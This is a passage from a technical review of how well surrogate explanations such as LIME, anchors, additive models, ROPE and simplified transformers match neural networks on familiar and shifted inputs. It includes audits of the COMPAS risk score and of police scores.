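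| Fitting inputs | Loss on nearby real records | Inputs flagged as anomalous | Outputs outside 0 to 1 | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled real records | 0.0064 | 4.2% | 3.6% | (baseline) |
| Resampled a second time | 0.0064 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Resampled, each feature shuffled | 0.0066 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 35.9% | 18.1% | 90.0% |

The typical gap between surrogate and forest was about 13 percentage points with LIME's own sampler and 8 with the resampled records. The loss was higher in all ten random splits, although these splits reuse the same records. The most important feature differed from the baseline in nine out of ten explanations, so an auditor would usually have named a different main reason for the decision. A predicted probability below 0 or above 1 is a useful warning, but people who use LIME mostly look at the weights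 and may never see the surrogate's output for another record.

Burger warns that the experiment cannot isolate one cause of the difference. LIME's sampler draws from the whole population instead of a neighbourhood, spreads its samples more widely, produces values that no record contains and ignores correlations between features. The shuffled records partly isolate the effect of ignoring correlations. Shuffling barely changed the loss, which suggests that broken correlations are not the main problem, but the shuffled values all came from 150 similar people, so there was little correlation to break. The test also favours the resampled records, because the evaluation records lie close to them. The ranking could be different for hypothetical people unlike anyone in the data, whom Burger did not test.

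### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues proved that this dependence on the neighbourhood is unavoidable. Let G be the set of readable models that the auditor allows, such as all linear functions. The distance between the network and this set is

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest loss between f and g at any input

In other words, it is the worst error of the best readable model. The theorem then is:

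If a surrogate g* from G, fitted around an input x₀, has a loss of at most ε everywhere in its neighbourhood, then its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, let x_adv be the input at which g* has its largest loss, and let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from x₀ to x_adv. The largest loss of g* on this line is therefore its largest loss at any input. This is at least d(f, G), because no model in G has a largest loss below d(f, G). The proof requires no assumptions about the network, the data or how the auditor fitted the surrogate.

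For f(x) = |x| with x between −10 and 10, and loss measured by the absolute difference, the best linear function is the constant 5, so d(f, G) = 5. A surrogate fitted between 0.25 and 0.75 is g(x) = x, which has no error from x = 0 to x = 10, even far outside the fitting range. At x = −10, however, it returns −10 while f returns 10. This error of 20 is well above the theorem's guarantee of at least 5.

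The theorem thus rules out a linear surrogate that is accurate everywhere, unless the network itself is close to linear. Fidelity need not fall steadily with distance, though. In the example, the surrogate fails just left of zero and never fails on the right. Failures may also be rare, since a single bad input is enough to satisfy the theorem, and the average loss over the second neighbourhood could still be tiny. For tabular features with no upper limit, the range in the example could extend to ±1,000, which would raise d(f, G) to 500. A bad input then certainly exists, but an auditor has to query the network to find out whether any real applicant resembles it.

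Han and colleagues altered the features that each explanation ranked as unimportant and measured how much the output of a life-expectancy network changed. LIME did best when they set features to zero, which is also how LIME makes altered copies of an input. Methods based on the network's gradient did best when they added a little noise instead. A test can therefore favour an explanation merely because both alter inputs in the same way.

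Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a related result for gradients, which are the slopes of a linear surrogate fitted in an extremely small neighbourhood. If an auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, its output and gradient at one input rule out no pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once the auditor also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Limits on the slopes also bound the surrogate's error, and a plain LIME explanation does not include such a bound. For example, if the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a surrogate with the correct value and slope at x₀ has an error of at most 2Lr at distance r, or 0.2 at a distance of 2 when L = 0.05.

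### Sampling closer to real data

Rahnama and Boström suggest fitting the surrogate to real training inputs near the input being explained. Burger's results on the Adult dataset support this for an auditor who cares about similar real people.

Because real neighbours of an image are hard to find, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (*Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, 2022) altered patches in ways that occur in real photographs, such as blur, noise or lower contrast, instead of painting them a flat colour. They also tried weighting the altered copies by how similar they look to people to the original image. On average, this weighting always brought the explanations of a clean photograph and a distorted version of it closer together than LIME's usual distance did. Realistic alterations alone helped less consistently. These tests measure how stable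 explanations are, but a stable explanation can still be wrong about the network. In a separate test on the two moons dataset, surrogates fitted to more realistic samples came closer to a surrogate fitted to real data, a result that Kleinlein and colleagues concede may seem somewhat trivial.

Realistic sampling also has a drawback for off-distribution inputs. Resampling real records would preserve the problem in the example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, where the surrogate relies on the wrong one of two features that always rise and fall together. LIME's unrealistic samples vary one feature without the other, so they would show which one the model uses. Real records are the better choice for auditing how the network treats people like those in the data, but an auditor worried about new combinations of features needs samples that contain them.

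### Sampling from a ball and fitting splines

Shrestha and colleagues changed both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. LIME's tabular sampler covers the whole feature space and gives distant samples little weight, which wastes many of them. Their method samples only inside a ball around the explained input, picking a random direction and then a random distance. The distances are distributed so that the samples need no weighting. The surrogate is a multivariate adaptive regression spline, a sum of terms such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), where t is the value of feature x at which the slope changes. Each term has the same shape as a ReLU unit, so the surrogate can follow bends that a linear model would miss.

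The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths. On average, the typical gap between the spline surrogate and the classifier was 64.8% smaller than LIME's. An earlier method called LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, reduced LIME's gap by 47%, so much of the benefit comes from the sampling. The spline surrogate's gap was 32% smaller than LEMON's.

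The gap remained large for neural networks. At LIME's default width, it ranged across the five datasets from 14 to 31 percentage points with splines and from 24 to 99 with LIME. On two datasets, LIME did worse than a surrogate that always returns 0.5, whose gap cannot exceed 50 points. On the breast cancer data, LEMON did better than splines, with a gap of 23 points at the default width compared with 29.

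All these gaps were measured on test samples drawn from the same ball as the fitting samples. Outside the ball, each spline term either stays at zero or continues in a straight line, so the surrogate misses any further bend in the network's output. The sampling also picks directions without regard to the real data, so a ball can contain impossible records, and a good score inside it may partly reflect accuracy on inputs that nobody will ever submit.

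Papers in this literature commonly test surrogates on the same distribution used to fit them. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list 13 earlier variants of LIME and add one whose surrogate is a decision tree converted into a small neural network. They, too, measure fidelity on altered copies of the input being explained.

### Rules that state where they apply

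LIME weights do not indicate which other inputs they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with a rule such as "no capital gain or loss, and never married", which predicts an income of at most $50,000. People can see at once whether the rule covers a given case, and it makes no prediction for cases it does not cover.

A rule A counts as an anchor for input x if it holds for x and

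precision(A) = the share of altered inputs satisfying A that the model puts in the same class as x ≥ τ

with τ usually set to 0.95. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples altered inputs, keeps the ten most precise candidates and continues until it is statistically confident that a rule meets the threshold. Among the rules that do, it prefers the one with the highest coverage, meaning the share of all altered inputs to which it applies.

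Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on people outside the data used to create them. For comparison, they also applied each LIME explanation to everyone in the test set, as a careless reader might. For a neural network with two layers of 50 units, the average results were:

| Prediction task | Precision of anchors | Precision of LIME applied to everyone | Coverage of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% |
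| Rearrest after prison | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% |
| Loan repayment | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% |

The LIME column shows how local surrogates perform outside their neighbourhoods. On the rearrest task, they were wrong about the network's prediction for one person in three, even though all the people came from the same dataset. Anchors avoid most of these errors but apply to very few people.

In one study, 26 students predicted a model's output for new cases or chose "I don't know". On one set of questions about a picture, they answered 40% of the time without any explanation and were right in 62% of those cases. Seeing one LIME explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. They answered 72% of the time and were right in 58% of those cases. With one anchor, they answered 32% of the time and were right in 93% of those cases. On the rearrest data, however, 98% of their answers were correct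 after one LIME explanation, the same as after one anchor.

Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary. In one example, a model placed a person just above the income threshold, with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions and would fit hardly anyone else. *ReasonX* (2026) compared rule-based methods and found that demanding more precision also narrows the rules. The paper's own method takes its rules from a surrogate decision tree and returns none if the tree is not confident enough about the input, whereas Anchors always return a rule.

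Two anchors can also contradict each other by giving opposite predictions for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments with four kinds of model, including neural networks, and found such conflicts for every model on every dataset. An auditor can at least see a conflict and query the network on the inputs where the two rules overlap.

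An anchor rule is less reliable for inputs unlike the data, because it limits only the features it mentions. The rule about capital gains and marriage also covers an unmarried person who works 120 hours a week. For tables, the anchor algorithm fixes the features in the rule and copies the rest of each row from real records. If none of those records has such long hours, the 95% precision was estimated without any such case, although the rule appears to apply. An auditor could add the observed range of every other feature to the rule, which would exclude the 120-hour week but not an unusual combination of ordinary values.

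## Global surrogates used to audit tabular models

A global surrogate gives a prediction for every possible table row, whereas an anchor rule does not cover most people. Auditors of credit, policing and court scores want this full coverage because they need to describe a whole model, not a single decision. But for rows unlike any in the fitting data, the prediction depends mostly on the surrogate's form, such as a line, a tree or a sum of curves.

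### How Distill-and-Compare works

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents an audit for people who cannot query the model. The auditor has only a table of past cases, which lists some of each person's features, their score and what happened to them afterwards.

The method fits two models to this table. The mimic model is the surrogate, and it predicts the score. The outcome model predicts the event that the score is supposed to forecast, such as a loan default. Both have the same additive form:

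output = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each h_i is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the output, and each h_ij does the same for a pair of features. The curves come from ensembles of short decision trees. Because the terms are added together, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's. For example, if the difference is positive at age 25, the score assigns more risk to that age than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues refit both models on many subsamples to tell real differences from noise.

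The audit covered four scores. None is known to come from a neural network, but the method would work the same way on one because it uses only a model's outputs.

Two of the audits examined scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for involvement in shootings. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

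The results were less clear for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of prior offences, and on the effect of age between 20 and 70. They disagreed about 18- and 19-year-olds. The mimic model assigned this group low risk, although the outcomes suggested it had the highest risk of any age. The mimic model also assigned more risk than the outcome model to African Americans and to women, and less to white defendants and to men.

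### Which findings depended on the audit data

The COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from Broward County in Florida, covered fewer than 7,000 people. Only 3% were between 18 and 20, and only 0.5%, at most 35 people, were over 70. The disagreements about age therefore come from the age groups with the least data.

Fidelity was also low overall. The mimic model was typically off by 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest, which is far more flexible, did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses.

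If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should make their largest errors on the same people. A test for missing features therefore measures the correlation between the two models' errors. This correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and at or near zero for the other three scores. The test can miss a feature that is used in the score but doesn't help predict the outcome. An auditor would particularly want to find such a feature, because there would be no good reason to include it in the score.

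Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that missing features make this kind of analysis of COMPAS invalid. The data lack the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the surrogate's age curve includes part of their effect. The same curve would misdescribe COMPAS in a county where the correlation was different, even if COMPAS had not changed. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questionnaire's 137 items are not used to predict risk. But the documentation that Rudin and colleagues cite lists the 22 missing items as inputs to the general risk score.

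Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age by looking at the lowest COMPAS score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. This minimum fell by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50, and by 0.021 after that. ProPublica had found a large effect of race using a regression that assumed a linear effect of age. In these data, the median age was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white people, so an error in the age curve can show up as an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted their age curve, adding race to a boosted-tree model reduced its error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, though they cannot verify this because the formula is secret.

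Their age curve is highest for the youngest defendants, while the mimic model of Tan and colleagues assigns low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds. The two reconstructions of the same score give opposite results for an age group with little data.

Differences between populations also affect the Chicago audit. Below a score of 350, the actual risk of a shooting barely rose with the score, and above 350 it rose steeply. Tan and colleagues suggest that the audit data may differ from the training data, or that the score's designers stretched part of the scale. They assumed that a good score rises steadily with risk, so they rescaled this one to do so before fitting the mimic model. If the score is badly calibrated for the people in the audit, the rescaling hides the miscalibration.

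The fourth audit used loans that Lending Club, an online lender, issued from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default most in 2007 and 2008, but the lender's score reflected this less strongly than the outcomes did. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have been slow to update its model. The lender refreshes its models periodically, so the finding may not apply to later years. Because the mimic model consists of trees, it would treat a loan issued in 2015 as having the effect it learned for the latest years in its data.

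### How lines and trees extrapolate

Fitting data do not determine how a model behaves outside their range, as *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) also shows. An auditor who can query the network can check whether the surrogate matches it there. In Distill-and-Compare, the auditor cannot query the network, so the surrogate's form determines what the auditor infers about the network outside that range.

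In the two-class network from the earlier sections, class B's lead over class A is 1.5x − 3 for x between 0 and 3, and 0.5x above 3. An auditor fits two surrogates to this lead at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The least-squares line is 1.3x − 2.8. A regression tree with four leaves splits at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and above 2.5 it returns 1.75, the average of the leads at x = 3 and x = 4. The table gives the lead, with the probability of B in brackets.

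| x | Network | Line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 (0.88) | 2.4 (0.92) | 1.75 (0.85) |
| 6 | 3.0 (0.95) | 5.0 (0.99) | 1.75 (0.85) |
| 10 | 5.0 (0.993) | 10.2 (0.99996) | 1.75 (0.85) |
| 20 | 10.0 (0.99995) | 23.2 (1.000) | 1.75 (0.85) |

The line is too steep outside the fitting range because it averages the network's slopes within that range. The gap between the line and the network's output grows by 0.8 per unit of x, compared with 0.5 for the tree. In general, when the line and the network slope in the same direction outside the range, the tree's gap grows more slowly than the line's if the network is less than half as steep as the line there.

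The ranking reverses for probabilities. At x = 10, the line is off by less than 1 percentage point and the tree by 14, because the line and the network both approach certainty. A line can therefore match a classifier's probabilities better than a tree does, but do worse on an output with no upper limit, such as a price. If the network levelled off at x = 4, the tree would stay within 0.25 of the network's lead at all larger x, while the line would be off by 8.2 at x = 10.

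Both surrogates also misrepresent the effect of x. In the tree, x has no effect beyond 2.5, while in the line its effect is 2.6 times as large as in the network's outer region.

In a more realistic example, Rudin and colleagues' age curve subtracts 3.0 points from the raw COMPAS score at age 70. A line with the slope they found for defendants under 33 would subtract 4.1 points, and a tree fitted to those defendants would subtract at most about 2.0.

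A regression tree's errors are harder to notice than a linear model's. A line eventually returns a negative price or an absurd score, but each leaf of a tree returns an average of outputs from the fitting data, so the tree's predictions always stay within the range the auditor has already seen. Random forests average many trees and have the same limitation. *How far does a random forest generalize from a 54-run LAMMPS+SPICA benchmark?* (2026) tested a forest that predicts how fast a molecular simulation runs on different hardware settings. The forest's top choice held up in 86% to 100% of tests within one type of hardware arrangement, but it failed at boundaries such as the step from one machine to several.

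Additive surrogates extrapolate differently depending on how their curves are built. The tree-based version that Tan and colleagues used is flat beyond the last split on each feature, while the classical version uses splines, which usually keep rising or falling. Two auditors who both report using "an additive model" may therefore get different predictions for an extreme income.

### Fidelity and accuracy on Californian house prices

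Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear surrogate the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

The numerator in the linearity score is the fidelity loss. A score of 1 means the network's outputs are exactly linear in its inputs, and a score near 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. On an artificial task whose target was x · sin(x) plus noise, the network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98 but had a linearity score of −0.01.

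In the housing experiment described earlier, which used only the middle 80% of incomes for training, the network had a single layer of 128 ReLU units. Eshbaugh gives the full results, including those for the lowest tenth, in a 2026 workshop poster. The table gives root mean squared errors against the real prices.

| Income band | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
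| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell by more than half in the lowest band and rose slightly in the highest. The network's error, however, rose by 6% in the lowest band and by 79% in the highest. The surrogate's error fell by 6% in the lowest band and rose by 17% in the highest. An auditor who checked only fidelity would have worried about the poorest areas and missed the network's large loss of accuracy in the richest.

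Eshbaugh attributes the low linearity score in the lowest band to highly nonlinear behaviour of the network there. The score could also be low because the network's outputs vary less in that band, since the formula divides the fidelity loss by their variance. Suppose the typical gap between surrogate and network is 0.4 in both the middle and lowest bands. If the standard deviation of the network's outputs is 0.68 in the middle band and 0.47 in the lowest, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.29, although the surrogate is equally close in both. The gap could also be larger in the highest band, despite the steady score, if predicted prices vary more there. Reporting the fidelity loss for each band next to the linearity score would show whether the gap changes between bands.

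### Fitting for the worst case

Lines and trees normally minimise the average error on the fitting data. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead minimise the error under the worst of a set of shifts, with a method called ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations). A shift δ adds the same small change to every input. With ℓ as the loss for one input, the method looks for the surrogate g that minimises

max over δ in Δ of [average of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)), over inputs x drawn from Q]

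The set Δ contains every shift that changes no feature by more than δ_max and whose absolute changes sum to at most s₀. Such a shift can change a few features moderately or many slightly.

The earlier example with two features that always rise and fall together shows why the worst-case objective helps. The network returns 1 when the second feature is at least 0, and the surrogate applies the same threshold to the first feature, so they agree perfectly on the fitting data. Suppose both features run evenly from −2 to 2, and a shift adds 1 to the second feature only. The network now returns 1 whenever the first feature is at least −1, so the two models disagree when the first feature is between −1 and 0, which is a quarter of the inputs. A surrogate that applies the threshold to the second feature has no error under any shift, so the worst-case objective selects it.

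Finding the worst shift exactly can be intractable. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound, in which every input has its own worst shift:

average of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))], over inputs x drawn from Q

This bound limits the loss under uniform shifts and any other shift that moves each input by its own permitted amount, including many changes in correlation.

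A low value also makes the surrogate more reliable for "what if" questions. Suppose loss is measured by the absolute difference and the bound is at most ε. When one feature changes by up to δ_max, the resulting changes in the surrogate's and the network's outputs then differ by at most 2ε on average. With ε = 0.05, the surrogate's estimate of the effect of a slightly higher income is off by at most 0.1 on average. Ordinary fidelity does not limit this error, as the two-feature example shows.

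### What robustness costs

The shift tests mentioned earlier used three datasets, each with two natural groups: 31,000 defendants on bail from two states, 19,000 pupils from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. Fidelity here is the share of people whom the surrogate and the network put in the same class, measured before and after the switch between groups. SHAP is another method that fits local linear models, and MUSE produces one global set of rules.

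| Surrogate | Bail, before → after | School, before → after | Health, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
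| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The single robust logistic model's agreement with the network barely falls under the shift, but it starts so low that it ends up no better than LIME's. On the bail data, the model agrees with the network on 61% of familiar defendants, compared with 79% for LIME. The paper emphasises percentage drops, which make this surrogate look better than it is.

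The versions with several local models are much better. They divide the data into clusters, fit a robust model to each and assign a new person to the nearest cluster centre. Their fidelity is at least about as high as the older methods' on the original group and clearly higher after the shift. The reader has to study several models instead of one, though LIME and SHAP used the same number here.

Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the low fidelity of the single models to using one simple model for the whole network. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a single logistic model fitted in the ordinary way, so it cannot separate the effect of simplicity on fidelity from the effect of robustness.

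Another test of ROPE used a model whose correct explanation was known, a logistic regression. The surrogates were fitted to the shifted bail data. The distance from the true coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

### Shifts outside the chosen set

A bound on the error over Δ does not cover larger changes. If the fitting data run from 0 to 4 and δ_max is 1, the method never queries the network above 5, so it would miss the extra unit from the earlier examples, which switches on at 6 and reverses the prediction. Widening Δ requires the surrogate to fit the network over a wider range with the same few parameters. For yes-or-no features, it also adds more impossible rows, because Δ allows fractional changes such as 0.4 of a previous conviction.

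The fitting procedure only approximates the worst shift, even within Δ. For logistic models, it estimates the worst shift from the slope of the loss at each input. For rules, it tries a random sample of shifts and keeps the worst. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the true worst-case loss is low.

A change in who applies is different from a change in applicants' features. Suppose a small group's features are far from everyone else's, and its share of applicants rises from 1% to 30%. No small shift of the existing rows reproduces that change, so the surrogate may match the model poorly for this group and still score well on the worst-case objective.

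In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much fidelity differs between groups within one population. They fitted additive models and shallow trees to neural networks on four datasets. For a network predicting whether law students pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 13.5 percentage points below average with the additive model and 11.5 points below with the tree. On the other three datasets, which cover income, intensive care and reoffending, the shortfall was between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Giving each group equal weight when fitting the trees did not consistently reduce the differences, and in one intensive-care test it increased them substantially.

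They also proved that the difference in approval rates between two groups under the surrogate equals the difference under the network plus the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the surrogate's output minus the network's. Suppose a network approves 60% of one group and 50% of another. A surrogate that wrongly refuses 5% of the first group and wrongly approves 5% of the second approves 55% of both. It agrees with the network on 95% of each group, yet the 10-point difference has disappeared. A fairness audit could detect this by comparing the groups' signed errors, but not by comparing fidelity.

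Another option is to retrain the network so that its explanations are more reliable when the data distribution shifts. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found that a model's explanations can become unreliable under such a shift even when its predictions stay correct. They train the model to give consistent explanations across distributions, and report improvements on images and scientific tabular data. An outside auditor cannot use this method because it changes the model being audited.

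More recent work also checks whether a surrogate's coefficients are stable. *φ-Table* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to the features that SHAP ranks highest, then refits it on 50 random resamples of the data. On datasets about aircraft noise and concrete strength, the coefficients were stable although fidelity was only moderate. Resampling uses only records the auditor already has, so the coefficients can be stable even when the surrogate matches the model poorly on inputs unlike those records.

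## Simplified transformers tested on unseen structures

Tests of tabular surrogates under shift are limited to existing differences, such as those between two states or two school districts. With an artificial language, researchers can decide exactly how the test inputs differ from the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used such a language to test whether simplified copies of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, behave like the original on new kinds of input. Some copies failed on sentences that the original handled well, so an auditor relying on them would underestimate the network. Another copy did better than the original, which would lead an auditor to overestimate the network.

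### The bracket language

The network learned a Dyck language, in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket has to be "}", and the one after that ")". To predict a closing bracket, the network must skip the completed pairs and find the right opening bracket, which may be far back in the sentence.

A sentence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing, whatever the bracket types. "( [ ] )" and "{ }" share the structure open, open, close, close, while "( ) [ ]" has a different one. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 sentences and tested it on three kinds of new sentence:

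- seen structures, where the pattern occurs in the training data but the bracket types differ
- unseen structures, where the pattern itself is new
- deeper nesting, where more brackets are open at once than in any training sentence

A transformer compares positions in a sentence through attention. Each position has a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them lists of numbers. The weight that the current position gives to position i is

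a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_j), summed over the positions j it can attend to

and the output is the average of the values with these weights. Two layers are enough for bracket matching. The first can work out how deeply nested each position is, and the second can use queries and keys to find the latest opening bracket at the right depth.

### Three ways to simplify attention

The surrogate in these experiments is the network itself with its attention simplified.

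One simplification projects the keys and queries onto a few directions. Stack the keys and queries from the training data as the rows of a matrix X. Its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, lists directions in order of how much of the data's total squared length each accounts for. If V_r holds the first r directions, the simplified score is

q̂ · k̂ = qᵀ V_r V_rᵀ k

The simplified score differs from the original by the dot product of the discarded parts of the query and key. If only two or three directions are kept, a person can plot every key and query and look for patterns.

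Clustering groups the keys and queries around a small number of centres and replaces each with the nearest centre, so a reader has only a short list of types to study. A key unlike any in the training data still gets a centre, much as every input gets a proxy in ExplainReduce. If the deepest centre stands for level 5, for example, opening brackets at levels 5, 6 and 7 may all get that centre, and attention can no longer distinguish them.

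One-hot attention gives a weight of 1 to the position with the highest score and 0 to all others, so a reader can describe each step as looking up one earlier position.

### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar sentences

Friedman and colleagues used two measures of agreement. The simpler one is the share of predictions on which the copy and the original choose the same bracket. The other compares their attention weights, p and p̂, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

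JSD(p, p̂) = ½ Σ p_i · log(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ p̂_i · log(p̂_i / m_i), with m_i = (p_i + p̂_i) / 2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights is 0 when the weights are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when no position gets weight from both models. If the original splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 between two brackets and the one-hot copy gives everything to the first, the divergence is 0.16, although both favour the same bracket. The two models may or may not make the same prediction, depending on the later steps.

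Four dimensions were enough for the simplified copy to agree almost fully with the original on seen structures, but agreement fell on unseen structures, where the original still did well. The original had learned a more general solution, part of which the copy lacked. Someone who had studied only the copy would have wrongly concluded that the network relies on familiar patterns and can't handle new ones. Simplifying by clustering produced similar gaps.

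Researchers usually choose the smallest number of dimensions that still gives good agreement with the original model. If they measure agreement only on familiar sentences, they tend to remove directions that matter only for unfamiliar ones, because removing them barely changes the measured agreement.

### What the projection discards

The errors seem related to nesting depth. The leading directions capture broad differences in depth, and the discarded ones help separate nearby levels, especially deep ones. Without the discarded directions, the simplified model can attend to an opening bracket at the wrong level.

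An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose keys and queries have two components. The first is 1 or −1, equally often, and separates shallow levels. The second is 0 for 99% of brackets and either 2 or −2 for the other 1%, which are deeply nested. The average square is 1 for the first component and 0.04 for the second, so a projection onto one direction keeps the first and retains 96% of the sum of the two averages.

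For a shallow query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the correct bracket gets a weight of 0.88 before and after the projection. For a deep query (1, 2) and the keys (1, 2) and (1, −2), the scores before the projection are 5 and −3, and the correct bracket gets a weight of 0.9997. After the projection, both scores are 1 and each bracket gets 0.5. If deep brackets made up half the test data, the second component's average square would be 2, and the same projection would retain only a third of the total average square. An auditor who ran the decomposition on those data would keep the second direction instead.

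A direction can rank low because the feature it represents is hard, as well as because it is rare. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 paper that builds on the bracket experiments, describes a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only the first two principal components of its internal representation, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. A plot of the first two components would have suggested that the network did not represent the hard feature at all.

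### When the simplified network does better

The copy with one-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, because it was more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. An auditor relying on the copy would have expected the original network to handle depths at which it makes mistakes.

A likely cause is that ordinary attention spreads out as the number of candidates grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this must eventually happen. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest score, and n the number of positions. The top position contributes at most exp(δ) times as much as any other, so its weight satisfies

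a_i ≤ exp(δ) / n

As long as δ stays bounded, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the correct bracket's score is 5 higher than all the others, its weight is 0.91 among 16 positions, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. One-hot attention always gives it a weight of 1. The effect extends beyond toy networks. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the average gap across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, was 5.69. With that gap and that many tokens, a head can give a single token a weight of at most about 0.07.

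One-hot attention helps only if the correct position has the highest score. Otherwise it removes whatever weight that position still had. Veličković and colleagues therefore advise against applying it to networks already trained with ordinary attention, where it can reduce accuracy.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 items, then tested them on larger sets. One network, which compared priorities internally and then combined the results softly, was right on 42% of sets with 4,096 items. A hard reading of the same weights was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested, so the network and its hard reading agreed on at most about 42% of the large sets. Ordinary softmax networks also had errors in their learned scores that a hard reading could not fix. These errors were a few thousandths of the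 priority range, which did no harm among 16 items but changed the winner among thousands.

Where the hard copy succeeds and the original fails, the copy shows that the network's weights contain a comparison that would work if the rest of the network used it properly. This is useful for improving the network, but not for auditing it as it stands.

### Code in other languages

Bracket sentences are artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers to complete computer code. They trained the models only on Java and tested them on other programming languages as well. The simplified copies again matched the original models better on Java than on the new languages.

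The gaps were larger for predictions that follow a rule. To close a bracket correctly, for instance, a network has to find one particular earlier position, and a small change in the attention scores can make it pick the wrong one. Many other continuations are common enough to guess from the last few characters, which requires only roughly correct attention. This matters for audits because people simplify a network largely to find the rules it follows, and a good average over all predictions may come mostly from the easy guesses.

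Part of the gap may arise because a network's top two options often have closer scores on an unfamiliar language, so a small disturbance can change its prediction. Comparing only predictions with similar margins between these two scores would separate this effect from a real loss of information.

### From small transformers to language models

The bracket experiment shows that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still match it poorly on new ones. It can't show how often this happens in models with billions of parameters. A large language model is trained on far more varied data, so fewer inputs are new to it. But the auditor fits the surrogate on a much smaller sample, so an input that resembles the model's training data may still be unlike anything in that sample.

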